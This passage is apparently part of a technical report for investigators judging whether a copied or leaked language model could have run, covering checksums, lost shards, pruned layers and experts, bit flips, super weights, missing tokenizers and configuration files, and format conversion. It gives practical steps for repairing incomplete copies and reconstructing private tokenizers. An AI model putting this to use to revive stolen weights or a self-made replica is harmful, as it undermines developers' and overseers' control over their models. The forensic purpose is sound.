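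A signed manifest is a list of the checksums of every file in the model, which the publisher signs with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the list is unchanged, then compare the files with it. The signature shows that whoever holds the private key approved those exact files. Because the checksums cover whole files, a repackaged copy will fail the comparison even if its weights are intact.

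Checksums are of little help to an outside investigator if the model is secret, because there is no public repository to compare the copy with and the developer may be the only one with the right checksums. Publishing the checksums would let others check a suspected leak without revealing the weights.

### Whether the published file worked

A match with the published file shows that copying did no damage, but the published file may itself be faulty. *Out-00136.safetensors seems to be corrupted with only 16bytes* notes that `hf cache verify` would pass the 16-byte shard because the server has the same 16 bytes. The command would also pass the empty Lyra 2.0 shards, whether they are harmless or the result of a failed upload.

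For a public model, the simplest way to find out whether the published files work is to download and run them. For a secret one, investigators have to ask the developer whether it has ever run those exact files. A developer may keep training checkpoints it never used, including some from runs that went wrong, and the version it offers to customers may be quantized, with different checksums.

If the developer confirms that a checkpoint with the same checksums works, damaged weights could not have stopped the copy from running. If it could not run, there must be another reason, such as a missing tokenizer or a machine with too little memory.

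## Experiments on models with missing or altered weights

A copy with some weights missing or wrong may still work, depending on which weights they are. Researchers have removed and altered weights on purpose, mostly to shrink models or to keep them running after a hardware failure. Their results help investigators judge how much a particular loss matters.

The results depend heavily on the test. Many studies use multiple-choice questions and only compare the probabilities the model gives to each answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. A damaged model can do fairly well on such questions and still be unable to write a usable paragraph, so tests that require writing are more useful to an investigator. Another common measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. A lower perplexity is better.

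### Removing whole layers

In most large language models, the layers share a running list of numbers for each token. Each layer reads the list, computes a correction and adds it:

new list = old list + the layer's correction

If a layer's correction is small, removing the layer barely changes the next layer's input and may do little harm. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* to choose which layers to remove. For each block of consecutive layers, they measured the angle between the list that went in and the list that came out. They deleted the block with the smallest angle and connected the layers on either side of it. They tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights and 32 to 80 layers.

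Their main test was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Accuracy stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then dropped suddenly to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The drop came after they removed 45–55% of the layers from the Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models. Llama-2-70B did worse on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, as soon as they removed any layers.

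*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method and found the same contrast between choosing answers and writing them. Removing 10 of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B lowered its MMLU score only from 55.0 to 52.2 (54.7 in the paper's main table). Removing about 27% of the weights of the smaller Llama-2-7B lowered its MMLU score only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on XSum, a test of writing short summaries, fell from 19.40 to 0.67. Llama-2-13B kept most of its ability to write summaries, so the damage is hard to predict even within one family of models.

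Both groups found that the last layer matters more than the deep layers before it. When Men and colleagues removed only the last layer of Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37. A layer's two main parts are attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. Removing the last layer's attention hardly changed the perplexity, but removing its feed-forward network raised it to 12.35.

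The choice of layers also matters. When Gromov and colleagues deleted the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B, except the last one, without measuring any angles, accuracy fell quickly towards the level of guessing. They repaired most of the damage with a little further training, which they call healing, on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. After healing, this method worked almost as well as choosing layers by angle. Each experiment fitted on a single GPU with 40 GB of memory, so somebody with an incomplete copy could probably afford to do the same.

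Research from 2026 makes it harder to predict which layers a model can spare. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) notes that studies of language models often find the middle and later layers the most redundant. It also cites work by Kim and colleagues on Llama and Qwen models, in which the layers that appeared redundant changed substantially with the objective used to find them. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares eight models and finds that some can lose more layers than others before their perplexity rises sharply, though it calls its explanation for the difference suggestive. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) describes a "recovery gap" in written reasoning that remains after a realistic amount of healing, or further training.

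### Removing experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers have many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If one of those experts is missing, the router can send the token to the one with the next highest score.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviveMoE*, tested DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion weights, with some of its experts missing. They work on Huawei's cloud service, where a chip failure can make some of a model's experts unavailable. To imitate such a failure, they set the missing experts' router scores to minus infinity, so that the router never picked them, and did no further training. The full model averaged 0.683 over ten test scores, most of them from multiple-choice tests. It averaged 0.679 with one expert in 32 missing, at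 even intervals, and 0.631 with half missing.

Removing the experts that each test used most made the loss much worse. Without the most-used half, the average score fell to 0.542, and the GSM8K score fell from 0.641 to 0.111.

It would be natural to conclude that the least-used experts are the safest to lose, but Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, found otherwise. They removed a quarter or half of the experts in every layer from models with between 21 billion and about a trillion weights, again without further training. One of their methods removed the experts that the router picked least often. Their own method, REAP, runs the model on sample text and scores each expert by how strongly it contributes when the router does pick it:

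score = average of (the router's weight for the expert × the size of the expert's output)

The average covers only the tokens that the router sends to that expert, so a specialist that is rarely needed can still score highly. REAP removes the experts with the lowest scores. For the two largest models, the results were:

| Model | Experts removed | Choice of experts | Writing code | Multiple choice |
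|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | None | – | 0.636 | 0.750 |
| | 25% | Least used | 0.516 | 0.606 |
| | 25% | REAP | 0.624 | 0.748 |
| | 50% | Least used | 0.010 | 0.506 |
| | 50% | REAP | 0.619 | 0.692 |
| Kimi-K2 | None | – | 0.631 | 0.780 |
| | 25% | Least used | 0.284 | 0.604 |
| | 25% | REAP | 0.640 | 0.773 |
| | 50% | Least used | 0.056 | 0.439 |
| | 50% | REAP | 0.624 | 0.643 |

Removing half of Qwen3-Coder's experts can therefore leave its coding ability almost intact or nearly eliminate it, depending on which half is removed. The table also shows that multiple-choice scores can be misleading. Without the least-used half of its experts, Qwen3-Coder could write almost no working code but still scored 0.506 on multiple choice. The mild losses that Li and colleagues measured come mostly from multiple-choice tests.

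The sample text also matters. When Lasby and colleagues chose experts using general web text instead of code, coding accuracy collapsed, and some of the reduced models wrote nothing coherent.

A model that still works without some of its experts may not count as the same model. *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (2026), a study of how to keep such models online, argues that a service with an unreachable expert is no longer running the intended model. This matters if an investigator is asking whether a copy was a replica, but hardly matters if the question is whether the copy could have produced output.

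### Wrong bits

A damaged file may still contain all its weights but have wrong values for some of them. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), researchers flipped random bits in the weights of Phi, a small language model, while it was running. The model's accuracy averaged 63.97 over 13 benchmarks with one flipped bit in one weight, and 61.92 with two flipped bits in the same weight.

An average of this kind can hide a few ruinous flips among many harmless ones, because the effect depends on the bit's position. A weight in bfloat16 has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale of the number, and seven for the fraction, which sets its exact value. For a weight of 0.015625, a plausible size, some of the sixteen possible flips have these results:

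| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01575 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.02344 |
| Sign bit | −0.015625 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0078125 |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.25 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 8.5 × 10⁻²² |
| Highest exponent bit | 5.3 × 10³⁶ |

In a bfloat16 weight of 0.015625, only flipping the highest exponent bit gives a value above 0.25. That bit is the dangerous one in nearly every weight, because flipping it multiplies any ordinary weight smaller than 2 by about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A single random flip has a one-in-sixteen chance of hitting it, and two flips in the same weight have a one-in-eight chance, which fits the slightly lower average for two flips. Float16, another 16-bit type, has only five exponent bits, so the worst flip turns 0.015625 into 1,024, which is bad but far less extreme.

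Storage faults usually affect more than one bit. Many disks store data in blocks of 4,096 bytes, enough for 2,048 weights at two bytes each. If random bytes replace such a block in a bfloat16 file, about half of those weights will have an absolute value of 2 or more, and about eight will be infinity or "not a number". A single value of either kind in a layer that every token passes through normally ruins the output, because the next normalization step spreads it to every number representing the token. In the input table, the same damage would affect only prompts that contain a particular token.

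A block of zeros is much less harmful than a block of random bytes, so overwriting the random bytes with zeros can often rescue the model. The risk depends on whether any of the lost weights was essential.

### Single weights and experts that a model needs

A few weights are essential. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of Llama-7B's nearly seven billion weights to zero, and the model wrote gibberish. Its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.11 to 35.14, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they restored that weight and set the 7,000 largest other weights to zero instead, the average accuracy was 69.22.

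They call the essential number a super weight. They found between one and three in most of the models they examined, and at most six in any model. All of them are in the down projection, the last matrix of a feed-forward network, and usually in one of the first few layers. A super weight multiplies a value that is already large and produces an enormous one, which stays in the running list through the rest of the layers. Without it, the model strongly favours common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

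In *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, Qin (2026) reports a similar result for neurons, the units inside these networks. Switching off three to ten of them destroyed a model's language ability. Almost all of these neurons were also in down projections, mostly in the outer layers.

Random damage is unlikely to hit a super weight. If a random disk block of Llama-7B turns to zeros, the chance that it contains the super weight is about one in three million. The result for the 7,000 largest weights suggests that losing any other block would make little difference.

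Mixture-of-experts models depend on a few essential experts. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one each from layers 1, 2 and 3. The model's GSM8K score fell from 89.61 to 42.38, and its writing became repetitive and uninformative. The researchers also identified ten such experts among more than 15,000 in DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Without them, its average on five hard reasoning, maths and coding tests fell from 75.64 to 1.81. Removing other experts at random left the average at 75.53.

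The DeepSeek-R1 result is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and Su and colleagues found in other models that such training does not change which experts are essential. When Li and colleagues removed every second expert from V3, they very probably removed several essential ones, yet its GSM8K score fell only to 0.523. Answer length may explain part of the difference. Removing the ten experts raised R1's perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, so it could still predict ordinary text reasonably well, but small errors may add up over thousands of tokens of reasoning, though neither study tests this explanation.

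### From a lost shard to lost layers

Gromov, Men, Lasby and their colleagues all chose which parts to remove and adjusted the model to work without them. Losing a shard, by contrast, removes whatever weights were stored in that file, and most loaders stop when weights are missing unless someone edits the model to account for them.

Llama-2-70B is a convenient example because Gromov and colleagues tested it. It has 80 layers, numbered 0 to 79. At two bytes per weight, each layer takes up about 1.71 GB, the input table and the output matrix about 0.52 GB each, and the whole model about 138 GB. The example is a calculation from these dimensions, which assumes that a program saved the tensors layer by layer in shards of at most 10 GB. An investigator with a real copy would read the boundaries from its index file. The calculation gives 15 shards, including these:

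| Lost shard | Size | Contents | Likely effect before any repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 GB | Input table, layers 0–4, part of layer 5 | Fatal |
| 4 | 9.8 GB | Layers 17–21, most of layer 22 | Uncertain, probably serious |
| 12 | 9.8 GB | Layers 63–67, most of layer 68 | Weaker model, once somebody edits it |
| 14 | 9.5 GB | Part of layer 74, layers 75–79, final normalization | Very serious, perhaps fatal |
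| 15 | 0.5 GB | Output matrix | Fatal |

Suppose shard 12 is missing. Layer 68 is incomplete, since its down projection and normalization weights are at the start of shard 13, so the simplest edit removes all six layers from 63 to 68:

1. Delete every entry for layers 63 to 68 from the index file, including the leftovers in shard 13.
2. Rename the tensors of layers 69 to 79 so that they become layers 63 to 73.
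3. Change the number of layers in the configuration file from 80 to 74.

A loader will then load the files as a complete model with 74 layers. Gromov and colleagues did the equivalent in memory. PyTorch typically keeps a model's layers in a list, and they made a new list without the unwanted ones. Either method takes a few minutes for someone who knows the format and needs no more hardware than the full model would.

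Six layers are 7.5% of the total, far below the 45–55% at which the Llama-2 models collapsed, and they lie in the deep part of the model, where neighbouring layers tend to be most alike. But nobody picked this block for its small angle, and Llama-2-70B lost accuracy quickly when Gromov and colleagues deleted deep layers without measuring angles. The edited model would probably produce readable text and do worse at maths, but this is a guess. Investigators who have the other 14 shards can check by making the edit on a duplicate and running it.

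If somebody deletes the missing entries from the index but skips the other two steps, the Transformers library may fill the six layers with random numbers, which is probably worse than leaving them out. *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) compared ways to replace a lost block of layers while training a Llama model with 500 million weights. Random numbers did worst, a copy of the previous block did better, and an average of the blocks on either side did best.

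That experiment is also the closest match to a lost shard, because the lost block was a run of consecutive layers that nobody had chosen to remove. But the models were small, with at most 1.5 billion weights, and the researchers kept training them after each loss. Their basic method also couldn't replace the first or last block, which has only one neighbour. They kept spare copies of the input table and the output matrix on other machines.

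Shard 15 is the smallest of the 15 and contains only the output matrix, less than half a percent of the model. Without it, the other 137 GB can't compute a score for any token. Losing shard 1 would be just as serious. It contains the input table and probably at least one super weight, because Yu and colleagues found those of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B in layers 1 and 3. An investigator who knows only that a copy contains 99% of the original's bytes therefore knows very little about whether it could work.

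In their experiments on mixture-of-experts models, Li and colleagues removed the same experts from every layer, but a shard usually covers only one layer or a few. In GLM-5.2, every entry in the shard behind the 16-byte file belonged to layer 78. If a lost shard held only some of a layer's experts, somebody can apply Li and colleagues' edit to that layer alone, so that the router stops picking the missing experts. If all of a layer's experts are missing, somebody can remove the whole layer. The shards that contain the first few layers are again the dangerous ones to lose, because the essential experts that Su and colleagues listed for three models are all in layers 1 to 4.

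### Fatal losses and repairs

On this evidence, a model works almost as well with a flipped fraction bit, a zeroed disk block that held no super weight, or one in 32 of its experts missing, provided that none of the missing experts is essential. Losing several middle or deep layers, or a quarter or more of the experts, normally weakens it, though depending on which experts are lost, it can become unable to write anything useful. A model stops working if it loses the input table, the output matrix, or an early layer with a super weight, or if a layer that every token uses contains a value of infinity or "not a number".

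Even a loss that stops a model from working may be repairable. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, and then training a small patch to one row of a matrix on an ordinary processor. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance in a new way instead of restoring the old value. This was one informal experiment on a small model missing a single weight, so it is weak evidence of how easily anyone could rebuild a whole shard.

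The missing weights may also be available from a related model. Many private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, with only slightly different weights. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same positions before and after fine-tuning. Someone who lacks the first shard of a fine-tuned Llama model could therefore take the corresponding tensors from the public original. The combined model would probably work, although it might lose some of what it learned in fine-tuning. This method isn't available for a secret model trained from scratch, because it has no public original.

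## Missing tokenizer, configuration or model code

A copy can contain all the weights but lack the tokenizer, configuration or model code needed to use them. How much this matters depends mostly on whether someone could get the missing part elsewhere or work it out from the weights.

A tokenizer or configuration can seem missing when it is stored inside another file or under an unexpected name. GGUF files normally contain both, so the lack of separate files for them isn't a sign that the model could not have run. Meta's own download of Llama 3 uses the name `params.json` instead of Hugging Face's `config.json`. In llama.cpp's *convert.py still fails on llama3 8B-Instruct downloaded directly from Meta (Huggingface works)*, users discuss a conversion script that failed on Meta's download. One of them points out that `params.json` seems to give similar settings but doesn't name the architecture.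 An examiner who searches only for `config.json` would report the configuration as missing even though most of its content is in `params.json`.

### Reading a configuration from the weights

If the configuration is gone, an engineer can still work out much of it from the names and shapes of the tensors. The example below uses the dimensions of Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model that the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023. The tensor names follow the style of Mistral's own files.

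| Tensor | Shape | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| `tok_embeddings.weight` | 32,000 × 4,096 | 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary; 4,096 numbers per token (the width) |
| `layers.0.attention.wq.weight`, and so on up to `layers.31` | 4,096 × 4,096 | 32 layers |
| `layers.0.attention.wk.weight` | 1,024 × 4,096 | Four query heads share each key head |
| `layers.0.feed_forward.gate.weight` | 8 × 4,096 | A router that chooses among 8 experts |
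| `layers.0.feed_forward.experts.0.w1.weight` | 14,336 × 4,096 | 14,336 units in each expert |

The third row concerns attention, which works in parallel units called heads. For each token, the model computes "queries" and compares them with the "keys" of earlier tokens to determine which of those tokens matter. Mixtral computes 4,096 query numbers and 1,024 key numbers per token, so there must be four query heads for every key head. The shapes don't give the number of heads, because the query matrix would have the same shape with 32 heads of 128 numbers, 64 of 64 or 16 of 256. Some models, such as Qwen3, have a small normalization tensor whose length gives the head size, but Mixtral doesn't.

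A conversion script from llama.cpp, which Debian distributes, can infer part of a missing configuration from the weights. If there is neither a `config.json` nor a `params.json`, the script takes the vocabulary size and the width from the input embedding table. It counts layers by looking for layer 0, layer 1 and so on until one is missing, so a lost shard would make it count too few. It divides the width by 128 to get the number of heads, a step that the code labels "guessed".

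For Mixtral, dividing the width by 128 gives 32 heads, which is right. But the script also assumes 32 key heads instead of 8, and its formula for the feed-forward network gives 11,008 units instead of 14,336, although both correct values follow from the shapes of the weights. An earlier version of the script always guessed. llama.cpp's *rework convert.py to read hyper-parameters from config.json* says that reading the file made it possible to convert OpenLLaMA 3B. That model has a width of 3,200 and 32 heads of 100 numbers each, so dividing by 128 gives 25 heads. A script that fails without a configuration file may therefore have failed only because it guessed wrong.

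Other settings can't be inferred from the shapes. The router's eight rows show that Mixtral has eight experts, but not that it uses two of them for each token. The script can get that number only from a configuration file.

The position encoding is another example. Mixtral, like most current models, keeps track of word order by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key. For a token at position p, pair number i (counting from 0) in a head of d numbers turns by this angle, in radians:

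angle = p × base^(−2i/d)

With 128 numbers per head, the first pair turns by one radian per token whatever the base is. The last pair turns by about 0.000115 radians per token with a common base of 10,000, and by about 0.0000012 with Mixtral's base of 1,000,000. The rotation uses no learned numbers, so no tensor records the base. Debian's script hard-codes Mixtral's base and context length (the longest text the model can handle). For older Llama models, it infers the context length from a normalization constant. If the constant is 0.00001, the script assumes Llama 2 and 4,096 tokens. Otherwise, it assumes Llama 1 and 2,048. This method is described as a hack in a code comment, but it shows that knowing a family of models can partly replace a missing file.

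An examiner can also find the missing settings by trying each combination. Three possible head sizes, eight possible numbers of experts per token and, say, four position bases make 96 combinations. All of them load without an error because the shapes fit. The right one should give the lowest perplexity on ordinary text. The text needs to be a few pages long because a wrong base may have little effect over a short distance.

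A missing configuration file is good evidence that the copy could not run as found, because vLLM, for example, would not recognise the folder as a model. If the architecture is familiar, the missing file is poor evidence for any stronger claim.

### A model without its tokenizer

DiscoResearch's *mixtral-7b-8expert*, an early community version of Mixtral, comes with a short sample program. In it, the tokenizer converts the prompt into numbers, the model adds up to 128 new ones, and the tokenizer converts the result back into text. The model's step works without a tokenizer, so somebody could enter a list of numbers and get a longer list back. The new numbers might encode a good answer to a question, but nobody could read it without the tokenizer.

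Another model's tokenizer usually doesn't help. As Together AI's *Tokens and tokenization* explains, the numbers (token IDs) are only positions in a fixed vocabulary, and different families of models give the same text different IDs. Suppose 1, 2 and 3 mean "the", "cat" and "sat" in a model's own tokenizer, but "sat", "the" and "cat" in another. The second tokenizer turns "the cat sat" into 2, 3, 1, which the model processes as "cat sat the". The same mix-up happens when the second tokenizer converts the model's answer back into text. With a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the words that reach the model are unrelated to the prompt.

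An examiner can narrow the search for the right tokenizer by comparing vocabulary sizes with the number of rows in the model's input table. The University of New Mexico gives 100,277 tokens for GPT-4's tokenizer and 200,019 for the one that GPT-5 uses. If the table has about 100,000 rows, the larger tokenizer can't be the right one, because it would eventually produce an ID with no row, which normally causes an error. The right tokenizer may not match the row count exactly, because developers often add spare rows and people who fine-tune a model may add tokens.

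A partly lost tokenizer is a milder problem. The list of tokens and their IDs may survive without the rules for splitting text. Most words can be split in several ways. For example, "cat" might be one token, "c" and "at", or three single letters. The tokenizer always produces the same split, and the training data contains almost no others.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried the other splits on three chat models, using 20 tests whose text they had split at random or into single characters. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) ran a similar experiment with six tests in 27 languages. The table gives the share of normal performance that remained.

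| Study | Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B is in both studies and did clearly worse in the multilingual one, although the tests were different too. Short written answers held up better than multiple choice in the first study but worse in the second. All these models remained usable. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of long numbers from the right instead of the left, Llama's accuracy at addition and subtraction even rose, from 36.5% to 70.2%.

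Base models, which have no chat training, did much worse. When given text split into single characters, they wrote things like "haviin gauests at your hoome". Zheng and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated an oddly split word about 91% of the time, nearly as often as the chat version. Neither version could tell such a word from a real misspelling. The researchers argue that both versions treat the text as full of typing errors, but the base model continues in the same style, while the chat model has learned to answer fluently whatever the prompt looks like.

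All these experiments kept the model's own vocabulary and IDs, so they don't apply to a copy with another model's tokenizer. They do suggest that someone with the right token list could manage with crude splitting rules, at least for a chat model and especially in English.

### Missing model code and the Mixtral release

Inference engines have built-in code for common architectures, but some new or unusual models come with their own program files. Without those files, an engine that lacks built-in support has the weights but no instructions for combining them. A GGUF file doesn't provide those instructions, because it holds settings and weights but no program for the computation. According to llama.cpp's instructions for adding an architecture, somebody has to define the tensor layout, add any unusual settings, choose the type of position encoding and program all the operations from input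 to output. The underlying software may not support every operation the model needs.

Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B on Friday 8 December 2023 by posting a link to an 87 GB torrent (a file-sharing download) with no explanation, according to Willison's *Mixtral of experts*, a post on a software developer's blog. The model has 46.7 billion weights, which take up 93.4 billion bytes at two bytes each, or 87 GB when gigabytes are counted in powers of two, so the torrent evidently contained all the weights. Fireworks AI's *Mixtral 8x7B on Fireworks* (2023) recounts that the release did not include the model code or any other way to run them.

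Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others, worked out the architecture from the names of the tensors and had working code four hours later. It published the code and offered the model to customers the same evening. The torrent contained only a base model, unsuited to chat, so the company fine-tuned it to follow instructions and put that version online on Saturday. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023), the official announcement, came out on Monday 11 December. Official code for vLLM and the Transformers library also arrived that Monday, according to the newsletter Interconnects. By then many people had run copies that came with unofficial code.

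The four-hour figure comes from the company itself, but DiscoResearch credits the same early code with helping it find a working setup. DiscoResearch's version scored 0.717 on MMLU, where guessing would score 0.25, and 0.571 on the maths problems of GSM8K, so the reconstructed code ran the model well enough to produce many correct answers.

An investigator who found the torrent's files on a server that Friday morning could correctly have said that the copy could not run as found, but by evening the same files were running elsewhere with nothing added to the weights. *Model Card for Mixtral-8x7B* warns that Mistral AI's later upload to Hugging Face has a different file format and different tensor names. A perfect copy of the torrent would therefore fail a checksum comparison with the official files there.

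Mixtral was a fairly easy case. Researchers had already published work on mixture-of-experts models, the tensor names were informative, and skilled engineers, for whom reading tensor names and shapes was routine, were competing to be first. According to Interconnects, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the names and shapes to find the ratio of four query heads to each key head, and the feed-forward networks are 3.5 times as wide as the model (14,336 / 4,096).

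Tensor names and shapes don't fully determine the code. A router, for example, can turn its scores into weights before or after it picks two experts. Suppose the scores for eight experts are 2, 1 and six zeros, and the code uses softmax, the usual formula, which makes the weights add up to one. Converting all eight scores before picking gives the top two experts weights of 0.46 and 0.17, while picking first gives them 0.73 and 0.27. Both versions run on the same tensors, and only testing the output shows which is right. A truly new architecture could involve dozens of such choices, and trial and error becomes much harder when several are wrong at once.

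### Public and private companion files

Missing files are a small obstacle for an open-weight model. The configuration, the tokenizer and any special code are on public sites and are tiny compared with the weights, so anyone who recognises the model can download them in seconds. The table of names and shapes above is usually enough to recognise it. A fine-tuned version of a public model can normally use the public files too. The missing files matter only if the machine was offline and nobody could bring them to it.

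Missing files may be a real obstacle to running a closed developer's model, though this varies between developers. OpenAI has published the tokenizers of GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a missing tokenizer wouldn't by itself stop someone from running a stolen copy of GPT-5. Anthropic hasn't published a tokenizer for its recent Claude models, and outsiders have tried to reconstruct it. In *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, Rando and Tramèr asked the model to repeat a text and watched the answer arrive over the network one token at a time.

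*ctok*, a newer program on PyPI, reproduces Anthropic's token counts without contacting the company. Its vocabulary for the models from Claude 3 to Opus 4.6 has 48,813 entries, and its counts were exact for all 250 code documents that its developer held out for testing. But the developer doesn't claim to know where Claude's tokenizer splits a text, because Anthropic's service reports only the number of tokens. The published description of the vocabulary files doesn't mention token IDs either. Without the IDs, somebody who had the weights and this list of likely tokens couldn't tell which row of the embedding table belongs to which token. The reconstruction can also go out of date. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* that Opus 4.7 appears to be the first model to change the tokenizer. ctok needs a separate vocabulary for that model.

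The weights may help match rows to tokens, because tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar rows. Two studies of how to hide prompts from the company that runs a model reached different conclusions about this. *DeepInvert* (2026) says that shuffling the vocabulary offers little protection by itself, because an attacker can often identify the shuffled rows by comparing them with a public model's. In *AlienLM* (2026), an attacker with the weights of a model adapted to a secret vocabulary identified only 0.11% of the tokens correctly, because many of the more than 100,000 tokens have similar rows. The results may differ because one secret table still resembled a public one more than the other did. A secret model trained from scratch has no closely related public model to compare it with, so its rows should be even harder to identify.

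Somebody with a running model could also treat its output as a cipher and study which token numbers are common and which follow each other. This might eventually work, since the model can produce as much output as they want, but it would take substantial research. A missing private tokenizer is therefore much stronger evidence that the copy was unusable than a missing public one. But a tokenizer is only a few megabytes, so whoever had enough access to take hundreds of gigabytes of weights could probably have taken it too, and may have stored it elsewhere.

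### Prompts and the chat template

Chat models are trained on conversations in a fixed layout, with special tokens marking where each turn begins and ends. The chat template, a short piece of text that usually comes with the tokenizer, describes this layout. A model without it can still run and generate text, but it may fail to answer the question, continue the user's message or not stop.

Zheng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how much the layout matters. They trained a small Llama model on instructions and answers, gave it prompts split into single characters, and measured the share of words in its output that were common English words. The share was 0.786 when they trained the model with the usual template and 0.070 when they trained it with none. A plain "Question" and "Answer" layout also worked, but they had trained the model with that layout, so the result doesn't show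 that a copied model would work with a substitute.

People can often guess a lost chat template, because the special tokens are in the vocabulary and tend to have descriptive names. Outsiders can learn a little about even a closed model's template. ctok's developer measured six or seven extra tokens around a single message in most versions of Claude.

The system prompt is easier to replace because it is ordinary text. A model can run without it, but the copy wouldn't continue the original agent's work until somebody gave it new instructions, so it wouldn't yet be a replica in Pan and colleagues' sense.

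## File formats and encryption the destination could not read

A copy can include all the weights and the small files that go with them, yet be in a form that no program on the destination machine can read. How strongly this suggests that the copy could not have run depends on how hard the problem is to fix. Converting the weights to another file format takes a script and some disk space. Working around an unsupported number type takes extra memory, an unfamiliar architecture usually needs a software update, and a compiled engine file may need a particular kind of GPU. Encrypted weights are in practice impossible to decrypt without the key.

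### Converting between containers

Safetensors, GGUF, PyTorch's older format and the multi-part files from distributed training can all hold the same weights. A converter reads the tensors from one format and writes them to another, renaming, joining or reshaping them if necessary.

Renaming the tensors is the easiest part of converting a model from one format to another. The query matrix of the first layer is `layers.0.attention.wq.weight` in Mistral's files, `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight` in Hugging Face's version and `blk.0.attn_q.weight` in GGUF. A converter uses a table of such names to translate between them.

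The converter must join matrices that a developer has split across several GPUs. xAI's *Grok 2* describes a checkpoint of 42 files, about 500 GB in total, which xAI prepared for exactly eight GPUs. In such a checkpoint, a matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers might be stored as eight slices of 1,024 × 8,192, which the converter stacks. Other matrices are split by columns, so the converter puts their slices side by side. If it did that with the 1,024 × 8,192 slices, it would get a matrix of 1,024 × 65,536, which a loader would reject. PyTorch supplies a tool that joins the parts of its Distributed Checkpoint files using the `.metadata` file.

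Mistakes in rearranging the weights are harder to notice. Hugging Face's library and llama.cpp both encode word order by rotating pairs of numbers in Llama's queries and keys, but they pair the numbers differently. In a head of 128 numbers, Hugging Face's code pairs number 0 with 64, 1 with 65 and so on, while llama.cpp pairs neighbours. A converter to GGUF therefore puts the rows of each head in the order 0, 64, 1, 65 and so on, and a converter in the other direction has to reverse this. If it doesn't, every tensor still has the right shape and the model loads without an error, but its output is poor or meaningless. An investigator who gets nonsense from a converted copy should check the converter before concluding that the weights are faulty.

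Model files can be converted to another format without changing the weights, so an unreadable format is evidence only that the copy could not run as found. The first bytes of each file usually identify its format: "GGUF" for GGUF, "PK" for PyTorch's ZIP archives, and a length followed by a curly bracket for safetensors. Investigators should record those bytes, the installed inference engines and their versions, any conversion scripts, the free disk space and any half-finished output. They should open older PyTorch files only on an isolated machine, because loading one can run code hidden in it.

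### Number types the processor does not support

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, with most of their weights in a four-bit type called MXFP4. Each four-bit code stands for one of the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, or its negative. Every block of 32 weights shares a scale, which is a power of two and takes up eight bits:

weight = value of the code × scale of the block

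For example, a code for 3 and a scale of 1/128 give a weight of 0.0234375. Including the scale, each weight takes up 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits.

Few GPUs can calculate with four-bit numbers directly, but software can unpack them first. According to vLLM (2025), its engine had separate code for two generations of NVIDIA chips when gpt-oss came out. The newer Blackwell chips handle the four-bit format MXFP4 natively. For the older Hopper chips, vLLM used code from OpenAI. Two weights share a byte in memory, and the engine unpacks them during the computation.

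Other engines at first did not support older chips. In *MXFP4 only runs on h100 or b100 or later versions*, kishan51 reported an error stating that MXFP4 models needed a GPU with "compute capability", NVIDIA's version number for a chip's features, of 9.0 or higher. Another user got the same error with an RTX 4090, a powerful gaming GPU with compute capability 8.9, but updating the Transformers library fixed it, which showed that the limit was in the software rather than the hardware. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* now gives the minimum as 7.5, which includes the T4, a chip from 2018.

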